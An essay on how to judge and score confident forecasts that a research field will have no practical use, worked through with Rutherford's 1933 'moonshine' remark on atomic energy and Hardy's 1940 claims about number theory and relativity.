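# How reliable are confident forecasts that a research field will have no useful consequences?

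## What these forecasts claim and how to score them

A forecast of no use is a claim that a research field will yield nothing of practical value, either within a stated time or ever. Scientists, review committees and funding bodies all make such forecasts. Some are passing remarks, as when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and others appear in formal reports used to set budgets. Several of the best-known ones turned out wrong and are often quoted as warnings against expert pessimism, but a few famous errors are weak evidence about how reliable such forecasts are in general. Judging that requires knowing what each forecaster claimed and how firmly, and having a way to score the claim once the outcome is known.

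### What counts as a field and as a use

A research field is a body of work whose practitioners share questions and methods, such as number theory or nuclear physics. Physics as a whole has plainly been useful and most single experiments have not, so a critic who broadens or narrows the field in hindsight can make almost any forecast seem right or wrong. A fair score uses the field as the forecaster defined it.

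A useful consequence is any effect outside research that occurs because somebody applied the results, such as a drug, a machine, a cipher, or a method that another trade adopts. Prestige and the training of students do not count, because every field would then have a use. Harmful uses do count, because people often argue that a field is harmless on the grounds that nobody can apply its results. If only benign uses counted, a field that produced only a bomb would be classed as useless and, by that argument, harmless. Spin-offs, meaning useful results other than the one the research aimed at, count against the claim that a field will yield nothing, but not against the narrower claim that it will miss its target.

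A stated forecast is a prediction that somebody spoke or wrote down, while an implied forecast is one that an observer infers from a decision, such as a refusal to fund. Such inferences are unreliable. A funder with money for one proposal in ten may turn down a field that it thinks has a fair chance of being useful because other proposals look better, or it may like the field but distrust the applicant. A refusal shows at most how a proposal ranked, not how likely the funder thought the field was to have useful consequences. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes inviting prominent pundits to join the forecasting tournaments he helped run for the US intelligence community. More than 90% declined, and some replied that they were not in the prediction business, which a funding body could say with more justification.

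### No use now, none by a date, none ever

People who call a field useless may mean that it has no use now. That claim describes the present, so contemporaries can check it, and a later discovery does not make it false. They may mean that no use will arrive by some date, say within twenty years. That is a forecast in the full sense, because it is either right or wrong when the date comes. Or they may mean that no use will ever come.

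Speakers easily shift between these claims, partly because "foreseeable" is ambiguous. Someone who writes in 1960 that no application is foreseeable before 1980 may be predicting that none will arrive by then, or only reporting that he cannot see one coming. If an application appears in 1975, the prediction was wrong, but it is still true that he could not see one coming in 1960.

A forecast that a field will "never" have a use can't be conclusively verified, however long we wait. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the logic with two examples. Nobody can conclusively verify a universal statement such as "all swans are white", and nobody can definitively show an existential statement such as "unicorns exist" to be false. "This field will never have a use" is universal because it covers every future year. One application in any year refutes it, while a century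 without one leaves the next century open. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), an excerpt from his 1934 book, Popper writes that a theory that survives its tests has passed them only "for the time being". The same is true of a "never" forecast, however long it survives. The opposite belief, that all research eventually proves useful, has the reverse problem, since one use supports it and no number of decades without one can count against it.

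A forecast that a field will "never" have useful consequences can be settled only by being proved wrong, so a tally of settled "never" forecasts will always show a 100% failure rate. The rest are still pending, however likely they seem.

Stating a horizon, the period a forecast covers, removes the difficulty, but many forecasts that a field will have no use don't state one. In a passage from their book *Superforecasting* that Econlib (2015) reprints, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner call a forecast without a time frame "absurd", though they don't think people who make such forecasts are usually dishonest. The speaker and audience share a rough idea of the period, so nobody notices that the forecast doesn't state it, but that shared idea fades over the years. A remark that its first audience took to be about the next decade can then seem to later readers to be about all time.

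A forecast needs precise terms as well as a date before anyone can score it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead, and found that he could learn little from it, largely because of how the forecasters had phrased them. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score. A 1983 forecast that large corporate farms under absentee owners would not account for a significant number of farms before 2000 is harder, because it doesn't define "large" or "significant". Claims that a field will have no "real" or "significant" application are hard to score for the same reason.

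### Confidence and calibration

Forecasters also differ in how sure they are, and ordinary words convey this poorly. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose team wrote it, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. When he asked his colleagues, all of whom had agreed to the phrase, what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack down to 20 to 80, according to Econlib's extract. Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, gives numerical ranges for a list of such phrases. "Some chance" covers 5% to 42%, and "slam dunk or sure thing" covers 95% to 100%. Even within the second, narrower range, the difference matters for the scoring described below, because 95% expresses a strong opinion and 100% a claim that nothing could overturn.

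Numerical forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated confidence and outcomes. Of all the claims that a person makes with 90% confidence, about 90% should come true. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so it can't be judged from the forecasts alone. It can't be judged from a single case either, unless the forecaster claimed complete certainty and was wrong. A scientist who gave a field a 10% chance of proving useful may have been perfectly calibrated even if the field did prove useful.

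Weather forecasters, who get their results within hours, were early to check themselves in this way. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the highest probabilities were much too high.

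A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell which fields are more likely to prove useful. Suppose that 10% of the fields that experts call useless turn out to be useful within some agreed period. That 10% is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a whole class of similar cases. A forecaster who says "90% no use" about every field is then perfectly calibrated, despite knowing nothing about any of them. A better forecaster might give fifty of a hundred such fields a 2% chance of proving useful and the other fifty an 18% chance. If one field in the first group and nine in the second prove useful, this forecaster is calibrated too, but only these estimates help a funder choose among the fields.

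### Two scoring rules and a worked example

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, which can then be averaged over many forecasts. In the two rules described here, lower scores are better. If q is the probability that the forecaster gives to a use, the Brier score is the squared error, (1 − q)² if a use appears and q² if none does. (Brier's original version adds the same term for the opposite outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened: −ln q if a use appears and −ln(1 − q) if none does.

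Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, lists absolute error among the possible penalties, but that rule is not proper. Under it, a forecaster who believes that a field has a 10% chance of useful consequences gets the best expected score by announcing zero, so a funder who scored its advisers this way would reward them for saying "never" even when they believed there was a small chance.

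Now take the 10% base rate and two forecasters who cannot tell the fields apart. One always says 99% "no use", so q is 0.01. The other always says 90%, so q is 0.10. The expected Brier score of the first is 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.9 × 0.01², or 0.098. For the second it is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.090. The expected logarithmic penalties are 0.47 and 0.33. The 90% forecaster wins under both rules, by about 9% under Brier and by a wide margin under the logarithm. Some other habitual answers show where the two rules part company:

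| Always says "no use" with confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.113 | 0.40 |
| 81% | 0.098 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.100 | infinite |

In the Brier column, the expected score at a base rate of 0.1 is 0.09 plus the square of the distance between q and 0.1. No forecast can avoid the 0.09. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the same number with its sign reversed as the score to beat in a place where it rains one day in ten. The rest depends only on the size of the distance, so forecasts of 99% and 81%, which are both nine points from 90%, get the same expected score.

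The logarithmic penalty depends on ratios. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of a use when the true rate is 10% is out by a factor of ten, and one who gives 19% is out by a factor of about two. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves more generally that, of two forecasts that miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions, the more cautious one gets the better logarithmic score. The difference arises when a field that the forecaster wrote off finds a use. The Brier penalty is then 0.81 for someone who was 90% sure there would be no use and 0.98 for someone who was 99% sure, and it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 4.6, and each further tenfold reduction in the probability given to a use adds another 2.3. For someone who was 100% sure, the penalty is infinite. MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes the whole bank on the wrong outcome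 and is out of the game.

Whether the rule should be this harsh is debatable. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. In his example, which uses the same base rate, an event happens one time in ten, and a flat forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 25%, even though it calls the event impossible. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that for any event with a true probability below one half, a flat forecast of zero beats any forecast of more than twice the true rate. They conclude, more mildly than Jewson, that the penalty should suit the task, and that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. The same test seems right for forecasts that a field will have no useful consequences. If the worst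 result of a mistake is that a modest grant goes elsewhere, the Brier score is good enough. If a government plans to skip precautions because experts say a field can have no consequences, it matters a great deal whether they mean a 1% chance or no chance, and the Brier score barely distinguishes the two.

Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Over a short run, however, an overconfident forecast can score better than an accurate one. If ten fields each have an independent 10% chance of finding a use, there is a 35% chance that none does. A forecaster who was 99% sure that each field would find no use would then beat one who was 90% sure, under both rules. Scores from small collections of cases therefore mostly reflect luck. MacKay warns that scores from different collections do not compare well either,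 because each set of events has its own base rate.

### Four questions for each case

Historical forecasts of no use seldom come with a number attached, so in most cases nobody can calculate either score. One can still record what a score would need. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy asks its staff for much the same things when they recommend a grant: a prediction, a percentage of confidence, a date by which it should come true, and later a score. For a forecast from the past, the questions are these:

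1. What were the exact words? Later retellings tend to drop qualifications, and a remark about one method can grow into a verdict on a whole field.
2. How confident was the forecaster? Without a number, the wording is the only evidence, and "unlikely" must not turn into "impossible".
3. What was the horizon? Where the forecaster gave none, the honest entry is a blank, perhaps with a note on what the audience would have assumed.
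4. What had happened by that horizon, and what has happened up to today?

Answering the last question requires both dates. A committee that said "not within twenty years" about a field that found its first use in the thirtieth year was right, even if anthologies of bad predictions include its forecast. For an implied forecast, the only answers to the first two questions may be the funder's decision and any reasons the funder recorded at the time.

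## Rutherford on atomic energy, 1933

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus, and in 1933 he ran the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, the leading centre for the study of nuclei. On 11 September that year he opened a discussion on the transmutation of atoms at the Leicester meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Less than twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

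Rutherford had heard such hopes for thirty years, and they had lately grown stronger. In 1932 two of his Cavendish colleagues, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, fired protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, at lithium and split its nuclei in two. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, a Sunday paper, Reynolds's Illustrated News, put the news on its front page and promised "limitless energy" and 160 times as much electrical power. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) think Rutherford probably made the moonshine remark out of irritation at such wild speculation.

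### What he said

The surviving versions of the remark differ in important ways. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints the next day's account from The Times, in which Rutherford was discussing bombardment with protons. He said that a single reaction might release much more energy than the proton had brought in, but that on average there would be no gain. He called the method "very poor and inefficient" and said that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were talking moonshine.

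Shorter accounts reported Rutherford's verdict without his argument. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in Nature of 16 September signed A. F., mentioned only a "timely word of warning" that hopes of power from transmutation "are the merest moonshine". The cable that reached New Zealand, printed in the Otago Daily Times as *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933) and in the Ashburton Guardian as *SPLITTING THE ATOM* (1933), was blunter and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. It also reported that the atom split into at least eighty constituents, apparently a garbling of the eighty-odd chemical elements in Rutherford's talk.

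Two versions are more cautious. In the wording that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford calls it moonshine to claim that we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The other version is from the Calgary Daily Herald of 7 October, cited in *Ernest Rutherford*, a page of collected quotations. Under the headline "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible", the Herald reported that Rutherford went on to say, "Some day the knowledge we may gain may be of practical value", although there was no indication of it yet.

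The physicist A. S. Eve gave a harsher version in his 1939 biography of Rutherford. In Eve's account of the Leicester address, Rutherford said that nobody could control atomic energy for any commercial purpose, and added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

These wordings are hard to choose between. The website Today in Science History attributes another, "a very poor kind of thing", to the same issue of The Times. Rutherford's biographer John Campbell warns in *Quotes By and About Rutherford* that quotations from Rutherford "alter with time and country".

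Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on which version of his remark is used. If he was speaking only of the means then available, he was describing 1933 correctly, not making a forecast. If he was ruling out power from proton beams like Cockcroft and Walton's, he is still right. Eve's sentence is a forecast because it includes the word "ever", and events refuted it, though "not likely" is weaker than "impossible". In none of the versions did Rutherford claim that nuclear physics would have no useful consequences at all. Doctors were already treating cancer with radium, and manufacturers were putting it on watch dials. Rutherford was talking about power, and if the Herald quoted him accurately, he expressly allowed that the knowledge might have some use.

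### Why a proton beam loses energy

Rutherford used figures to explain the difficulty in a lecture of January 1936, which Badash and colleagues summarise. When a proton splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million electron volts (MeV), far more than the proton carries. But only about one proton in a hundred million splits a nucleus. A nucleus is some ten thousand times narrower than its atom, and its positive charge repels the positively charged proton. Most protons miss and lose their energy to the target's electrons.

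Let *p* be the fraction of protons that cause a reaction, *Q* the energy each reaction releases and *E* the energy of each proton. The reactions then release *pQ/E* for every unit of energy in the beam. With 1 MeV protons, *Q* = 17 MeV and *p* = 10⁻⁸, this ratio is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about one six-millionth. For the reactions to release as much energy as the beam carries, one proton in seventeen would have to cause a reaction.

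The figure of 160 in Reynolds's seems to come from the same calculation without *p*. Its sub-headline gave 100,000 volts as the voltage that split the atom, which corresponds to a proton energy of 0.1 MeV. Dividing 17 MeV by 0.1 MeV gives 170, roughly the gain if every proton hit.

Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, told the press after Rutherford's speech that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". That was too hopeful, since aim would have had to improve several million times over, and better aim would not have reduced the energy lost to electrons. A more fundamental problem was that one reaction in the lithium did not trigger another, so the experimenter had to supply the energy for each one separately.

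### How a chain reaction escapes the limit

Rutherford's remark is true of a single reaction but not of a chain reaction (Europhysics News, 2011). The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified at the Cavendish in 1932, makes a chain reaction possible. Because it has no charge, nuclei do not repel it and it loses almost no energy to electrons, so it can travel through a block of material until a nucleus absorbs it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome later found that slow neutrons cause transmutations more readily than fast ones, the reverse of what experimenters were used to with protons.

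That deals with the aiming, but somebody still has to supply the neutrons. Suppose, however, that a nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron, and in splitting releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape through the surface of the block. Impurities capture others, and so do nuclei that fail to split. Let *k* be the average number that go on to split another nucleus. The first splitting then leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

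1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

At *k* = 0.9, one splitting leads to a total of ten, and at *k* = 0.999, to a thousand. As *k* approaches 1, the total grows without limit, so the energy spent producing the first neutron becomes negligible compared with the energy released. At exactly 1 the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor, and above 1 it grows. If *k* were 2, the eightieth generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

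Neutrons arise throughout the block but leave only through its surface, so a larger block of the same shape loses a smaller share of them. Below a certain mass, called the critical mass, *k* therefore stays under 1.

Rutherford came close to stating the requirement himself. In the 1936 lecture he said the neutron's effectiveness at low speeds opened "new possibilities", provided that someone could produce slow neutrons in quantity using little energy. A chain reaction does this because it makes its own neutrons. Rutherford lacked a nucleus that would sustain one. That nucleus was a missing complement, a discovery his field still needed before anyone could put it to use.

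The Soviet theorist Lev Landau gave a better answer in 1934, because he told his listeners which discovery should change their minds. When asked about atomic energy, he said that producing it with charged particles looked like fiction, but that if anyone found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". Niels Bohr, by contrast, said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical atomic energy seemed to become. His pessimism was broader than Rutherford's dismissal of proton beams, and he expressed it less than three years before the discovery that Landau had described.

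### What Szilard did

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Berlin in the spring of 1933, soon after Hitler came to power. He was living in London when he read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. He had recently read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about a war with atomic bombs. By his own account, he was crossing a London street when he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a chain reaction.

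Popular accounts, such as Rincón Educativo's *Leó Szilárd conceives the idea of the nuclear chain reaction*, often date Szilard's idea of the chain reaction to 12 September 1933, the day after the speech. The philosopher Toby Ord also writes in *The Precipice* that Szilard had the idea "the very next morning". But Ord concedes in a footnote, quoted in Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), that both the timing and how much Szilard had worked out are in dispute. Szilard himself was vague about the date, recalling that he read the speech around the time of the meeting, in August, September or October.

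Badash and colleagues give a different order of events, in which Szilard first visited Rutherford and proposed a chain in two stages. Alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, would knock protons out of light elements, and those protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Both stages depend on charged particles that nearly always miss, so *k* would have been minute, and Rutherford had no patience with the plan. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office", Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. In this account, the rebuff may have turned his thoughts to neutrons. If so, he did not yet have the complete idea on the morning after the speech. The evidence does not date the idea much more precisely than the last months of 1933.

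At that point Szilard had a condition but knew of no element that satisfied it. He thought beryllium might, because a mistaken published value for the mass of helium made the beryllium nucleus look unstable. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the neutron chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In an interview on Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Szilard applied for the patent because Rutherford's rejection had annoyed him. Szilard also wanted to test every element, but could not raise the £2,000 he sought for the work. By the end of 1938 both beryllium and indium had failed, and he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent.

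### From fission to the first reactor

That same December, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons in Berlin. They expected radium among the products but found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the neutron had set the nucleus wobbling like a drop of liquid until it broke in two, releasing about 200 MeV. When Frisch explained this to Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Frisch named the process fission.

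Uranium satisfied Szilard's condition. In March and April 1939, teams in New York and Paris measured averages of 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission; the correct value is about 2.5. Szilard, by then in New York, had already cabled London to disregard his letter about the patent. Fermi, who had also moved to New York, set out to produce a chain reaction in natural uranium, using graphite to slow the neutrons. His team needed uranium and graphite of unprecedented purity and built dozens of experimental piles, first at Columbia University and then in Chicago, where the first reactor ran on 2 December 1942. A reactor first generated electricity in 1951.

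The first reactor ran a little over nine years after Rutherford's speech, and nuclear power first generated electricity about eighteen years after it. He died in 1937, before either happened. If his audience assumed that he meant the next five years, he was right even in Eve's version.

### Did he believe it?

The historian of science John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock nuclear energy, and that his negative statements were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon.

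Some evidence suggests that Rutherford took the prospect of atomic energy seriously. In 1916, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he hoped that nobody would learn to release the energy of radium quickly until people had learned to live without war. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear experiments might some day bear on the country's defence. Hankey thought he meant it. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether this was foresight or idle chatter.

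The evidence for a policy of concealment is much weaker. Rutherford voiced the wartime hope at a public meeting, which would be odd if he meant to keep a military secret. In the Leicester talk itself he predicted that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research", and in 1936 he told another audience that slow neutrons might open the way to useful energy. Anyone who wished to hide that route would have kept quiet about neutrons. He could also be as dismissive in private as in public. He once assured his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, that atomic disintegration was no cause for alarm, because on a planet this old it would have happened long ago if it were feasible. He added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights". After Szilard's visit, he told the first colleague he met in the corridor how astonished he was by the proposal.

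It seems likelier that Rutherford meant what he said about proton beams, which was correct, and kept a more open mind about neutrons. If Jenkin is right after all, the remark was not an error of judgment, because it did not express what Rutherford thought, but it would still have misled anyone who relied on it.

### Fermi's ten percent

In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist who had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933, replied that ten percent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of ...". Rabi said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor called his death a remote possibility, meaning ten percent, he would get excited about it. Fermi was running the reactor within four years.

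Ord cites this exchange, along with Rutherford's remark, as a warning against trusting confident dismissals. Aird answers that Fermi's estimate may not have been a failed forecast, because Fermi may have been well calibrated and this may have been one of the times when an event with a 10% chance happened. Checking this would require a larger set of Fermi's predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

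A commenter on Aird's essay objected that the exact figure is a distraction. Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, the commenter argued, so the world's leading expert on neutrons lacked most of the information needed to settle the question. He did lack it, but 10% may have been a reasonable estimate given what was known in 1939. The outcome counts somewhat against Fermi, since a forecast of 50% would have scored better under either of the rules described earlier, but a single case is weak evidence.

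His words are harder to defend. Most listeners would take "remote possibility" to mean they could forget the matter, and he gave the number only when asked directly. The same commenter pointed out that a sound estimate phrased like a dismissal does an audience the same harm as a wrong one. Rabi had a different complaint. He accepted the ten percent but disputed what followed from it, because a one-in-ten chance of an atomic bomb calls for action even though one will probably not be built.

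### A forecast that provoked its own refutation

Ord calls Rutherford's prediction "partly self-defeating", since Szilard was provoked by its confidence to look for a way around it. Aird therefore finds the error less surprising, because the idea of a chain reaction did not follow so soon by coincidence. Another commenter argued that the episode instead shows how unpredictable research is, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would inspire the idea. If such forecasts regularly backfire, the commenter added, people should trust them even less.

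Both replies give the provocation more weight than the history supports. Hahn and Strassmann were following up Fermi's work on uranium and owed nothing to Szilard, whose patent was secret and favoured the wrong element. Once they had reported fission, others saw the possibility of a chain reaction without his help. At Columbia, John Dunning wrote in his notebook on 26 January 1939 that secondary neutrons would make "a self perpetuating neutron reaction" possible, something he said he had considered since 1932–35. The group in Paris measured the neutrons independently. Szilard did speed up the American work, and the US government assigned the basic reactor patent to him and Fermi jointly, so without the moonshine remark the first reactor might have come somewhat later, but it would very probably still have come. To the extent that Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy, he made an ordinary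 error about what nuclei can do.

If a forecast failed only because it annoyed someone into proving it wrong, it would still be false and should be scored as false. The forecaster would have misjudged people as well as nature. Unlike a weather forecast, a famous physicist's statement to the newspapers that something cannot be done can affect the outcome, because it gives ambitious readers a reason to try. The physicist should allow for that in the estimate. The same statement in a reviewer's confidential report provokes nobody, and may even help to make the forecast come true if the money goes elsewhere.

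## Hardy on number theory and relativity, 1940

Unlike Rutherford, who had no great stake in whether atoms could supply power, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy admitted that he had a stake in his forecast. He made it in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940, reissued 1992), a short book defending a life spent on pure mathematics. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found "any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity", and he thought it "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". Number theory, Hardy's own field, is the study of whole numbers, especially primes. Relativity is Albert Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity.

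Hardy described the state of knowledge in 1940 and then made a forecast that covered only "many years", which is a vague period. Critics usually cite the atomic bomb and the encryption that protects internet traffic against him, but whether these count depends on how long that period is. If it means about twenty years, the forecast can be scored, and the results differ for number theory and relativity.

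### "Real" and "trivial" mathematics

Hardy called mathematics "real" if it had lasting aesthetic value, as in the work of Fermat, Euler, Gauss and Abel. He also counted Einstein and the quantum physicist Paul Dirac as real mathematicians, so his distinction is not between pure and applied mathematics. He called the useful remainder "trivial", including school algebra, elementary calculus and whatever else a good engineer needs. He hesitated to call ballistics and aerodynamics trivial because they were so elaborate, but he found both too ugly and dull to be real.

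Hardy called a science useful if its development increased people's material well-being, even indirectly. Later in the book he narrowed this to knowledge likely to add to human comfort "now or in the comparatively near future", and concluded that most higher mathematics was useless. A field could therefore be useless in this narrower sense in 1940 and useful in 1980. He treated harm as a separate question, so he gave war its own chapter.

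Hardy also hedged. He wrote that relativity and quantum mechanics were almost as useless as number theory "at present, at any rate", and added, "Time may change all this." He pointed out that nobody had foreseen how physicists would use matrices and groups, and accepted that other highbrow mathematics might become useful just as unexpectedly.

Hardy defined real mathematics by its beauty and thought that it merely happened to be useless, as Alan Cain shows in his notes to *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019). This definition kept Hardy from making his forecast impossible to refute by reclassifying as trivial any mathematics that proved useful. Cain also lists twenty passages by later writers who get Hardy's view wrong, some of them claiming that he boasted of his uselessness or fervently hoped that nobody would ever apply his results. In fact, Hardy wrote that no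 mathematician would be foolish enough to regret an application of number theory that relieved suffering.

### Did the bomb need relativity?

Hardy based the chapter on an essay he had published in a Cambridge student magazine in January 1940. In March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a secret memorandum for the British government explaining how a few kilograms of uranium-235 could make a bomb. Hardy dated the book's preface 18 July. Skovsmose (2024), in *Hardy's deep sigh*, regards Hiroshima as proof that relativity had become part of warfare, and calls Hardy's appeal to relativity "simply wrong".

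That depends on what relativity contributed. According to Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², a body that gives off energy *E* loses mass *E*/*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the products together weigh less than the neutron and nucleus did, by about a fifth of a proton's mass. Multiplying the lost mass by *c*² gives about 200 MeV, which matches the energy released.

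Physicists can get almost the same figure without relativity. Suppose that the nucleus splits into barium, with 56 protons, and krypton, with 36. At the moment they separate, their centres are about 14 femtometres apart (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre). Both are positively charged, so they repel each other, and the ordinary law of electrostatics gives the energy of the repulsion:

1.44 × 56 × 36 / 14 ≈ 207 MeV,

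where 1.44 is the constant for two protons in these units. Frisch also detected the fragments in the laboratory within weeks of the discovery of fission, and their energy was there to be measured whether or not anyone could explain it.

The equation also holds for every other release of energy. Exploding gunpowder loses mass too, though far too little to weigh, and people invented gunpowder without relativity. Experimenters had to find out by measurement whether uranium can sustain a chain reaction, because relativity does not predict it. They could still have built the bomb without Einstein's equation, though the missing mass would have puzzled them.

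Relativity did help with the research that preceded the bomb. Nuclear physicists compared the masses of nuclei to judge which reactions would release energy, and a wrong value for helium's mass led Szilard to pin his hopes on beryllium. Even so, the bomb does not seem to refute Hardy's forecast, because relativity explains its energy but played only a small part in its making. The forecast failed within five years only if that part is enough to make the bomb a use of relativity. Hardy was luckier with quantum mechanics, which nuclear physicists relied on much more. His January essay listed it among the subjects without a warlike purpose, but the book's version of the sentence leaves it out, and he did not explain why.

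In January 1945, five years after Hardy's book, the chemist Michael Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had written a popular book on relativity, appeared on the BBC's Brains Trust, a radio panel that answered questions from the public. They were asked what technical uses relativity might have. Polanyi (1962) recalled in *The Republic of Science* that neither of them could think of any, seven months before the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

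Polanyi took the bomb to be the use that he and Russell had missed, and told the story to support his view that nobody can steer research towards practical ends. He also noted that scientists had to make a dozen or more other major discoveries before they could combine them with relativity to make a bomb. He was probably too hard on himself and Russell. They had failed to name a use but had not predicted that there would be none, and the work on the bomb was secret. If relativity contributed as little to the bomb as the calculation above suggests, their answer was also nearly right.

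### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a better example, and *A mathematician's apology* (2016), a review of Hardy's book in Plus magazine, cites it against him. A receiver calculates its position from how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites, and the signals travel 300 metres in a microsecond. Compared with a clock on the ground, a GPS satellite's clock loses about 7 microseconds a day because of the satellite's speed and gains about 45 because gravity is weaker at that height. The net gain of 38 microseconds adds an error of about 11 kilometres a day to the measured distance.

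Most of those 11 kilometres would cancel out of the user's position, because nearly the same error affects every satellite and the receiver already corrects for errors in its own clock. Popular accounts often present the full 11 kilometres as the position error. Engineers could also have measured the drift in orbit and adjusted the clocks to remove it without knowing the cause. In practice they used the theory to calculate the correction beforehand. On a test satellite launched in 1977, they left the correction switched off for the first few weeks, and the clock gained time at a rate within about 1% of the prediction.

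The US Department of Defense built GPS, and its forces use it to guide weapons, so this is clearly a warlike purpose. It came 37 years after Hardy's book. Hardy was therefore badly wrong about relativity if the atomic bomb counts as an application of it, and right otherwise.

### Number theory and public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key, perhaps by sending a courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different one for decrypting it. The best-known system is RSA, named after its inventors Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. With very small numbers, it works like this:

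1. The recipient chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. She chooses a number that shares no factor with 20, say 3. She then looks for a number that, multiplied by 3, gives one more than a multiple of 20. The number 7 will do, since 3 × 7 = 21. She publishes 33 and 3 as the public key and keeps 7 as the private key.
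4. The sender's message is the number 4. He raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
5. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and takes the remainder, which is 4. (To check this by hand, replace 31 with −2, which is 33 less. Then (−2)⁷ = −128, and adding 4 × 33 gives 4.)

This works because of a theorem that Euler proved in the eighteenth century, extending one of Fermat's. If a number shares no factor with 33, its twentieth power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 21, which amounts to multiplying it by 1. The few messages that do share a factor with 33 also come back correctly, though proving this takes a slightly longer argument. An eavesdropper who wants the private key needs the number 20, and the obvious way to find it is to factor 33 into primes. That is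 easy for 33, but real keys commonly use products of more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to be able to factor.

Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, and confident statements about its difficulty have not held up well. Skovsmose quotes a textbook on applied number theory that estimated factoring a large number would take 40 trillion years. The 1983 edition gave this estimate for a 100-digit number, and the 1997 edition gave it for a 200-digit number. In 2005, a German team factored a 200-digit product of two primes.

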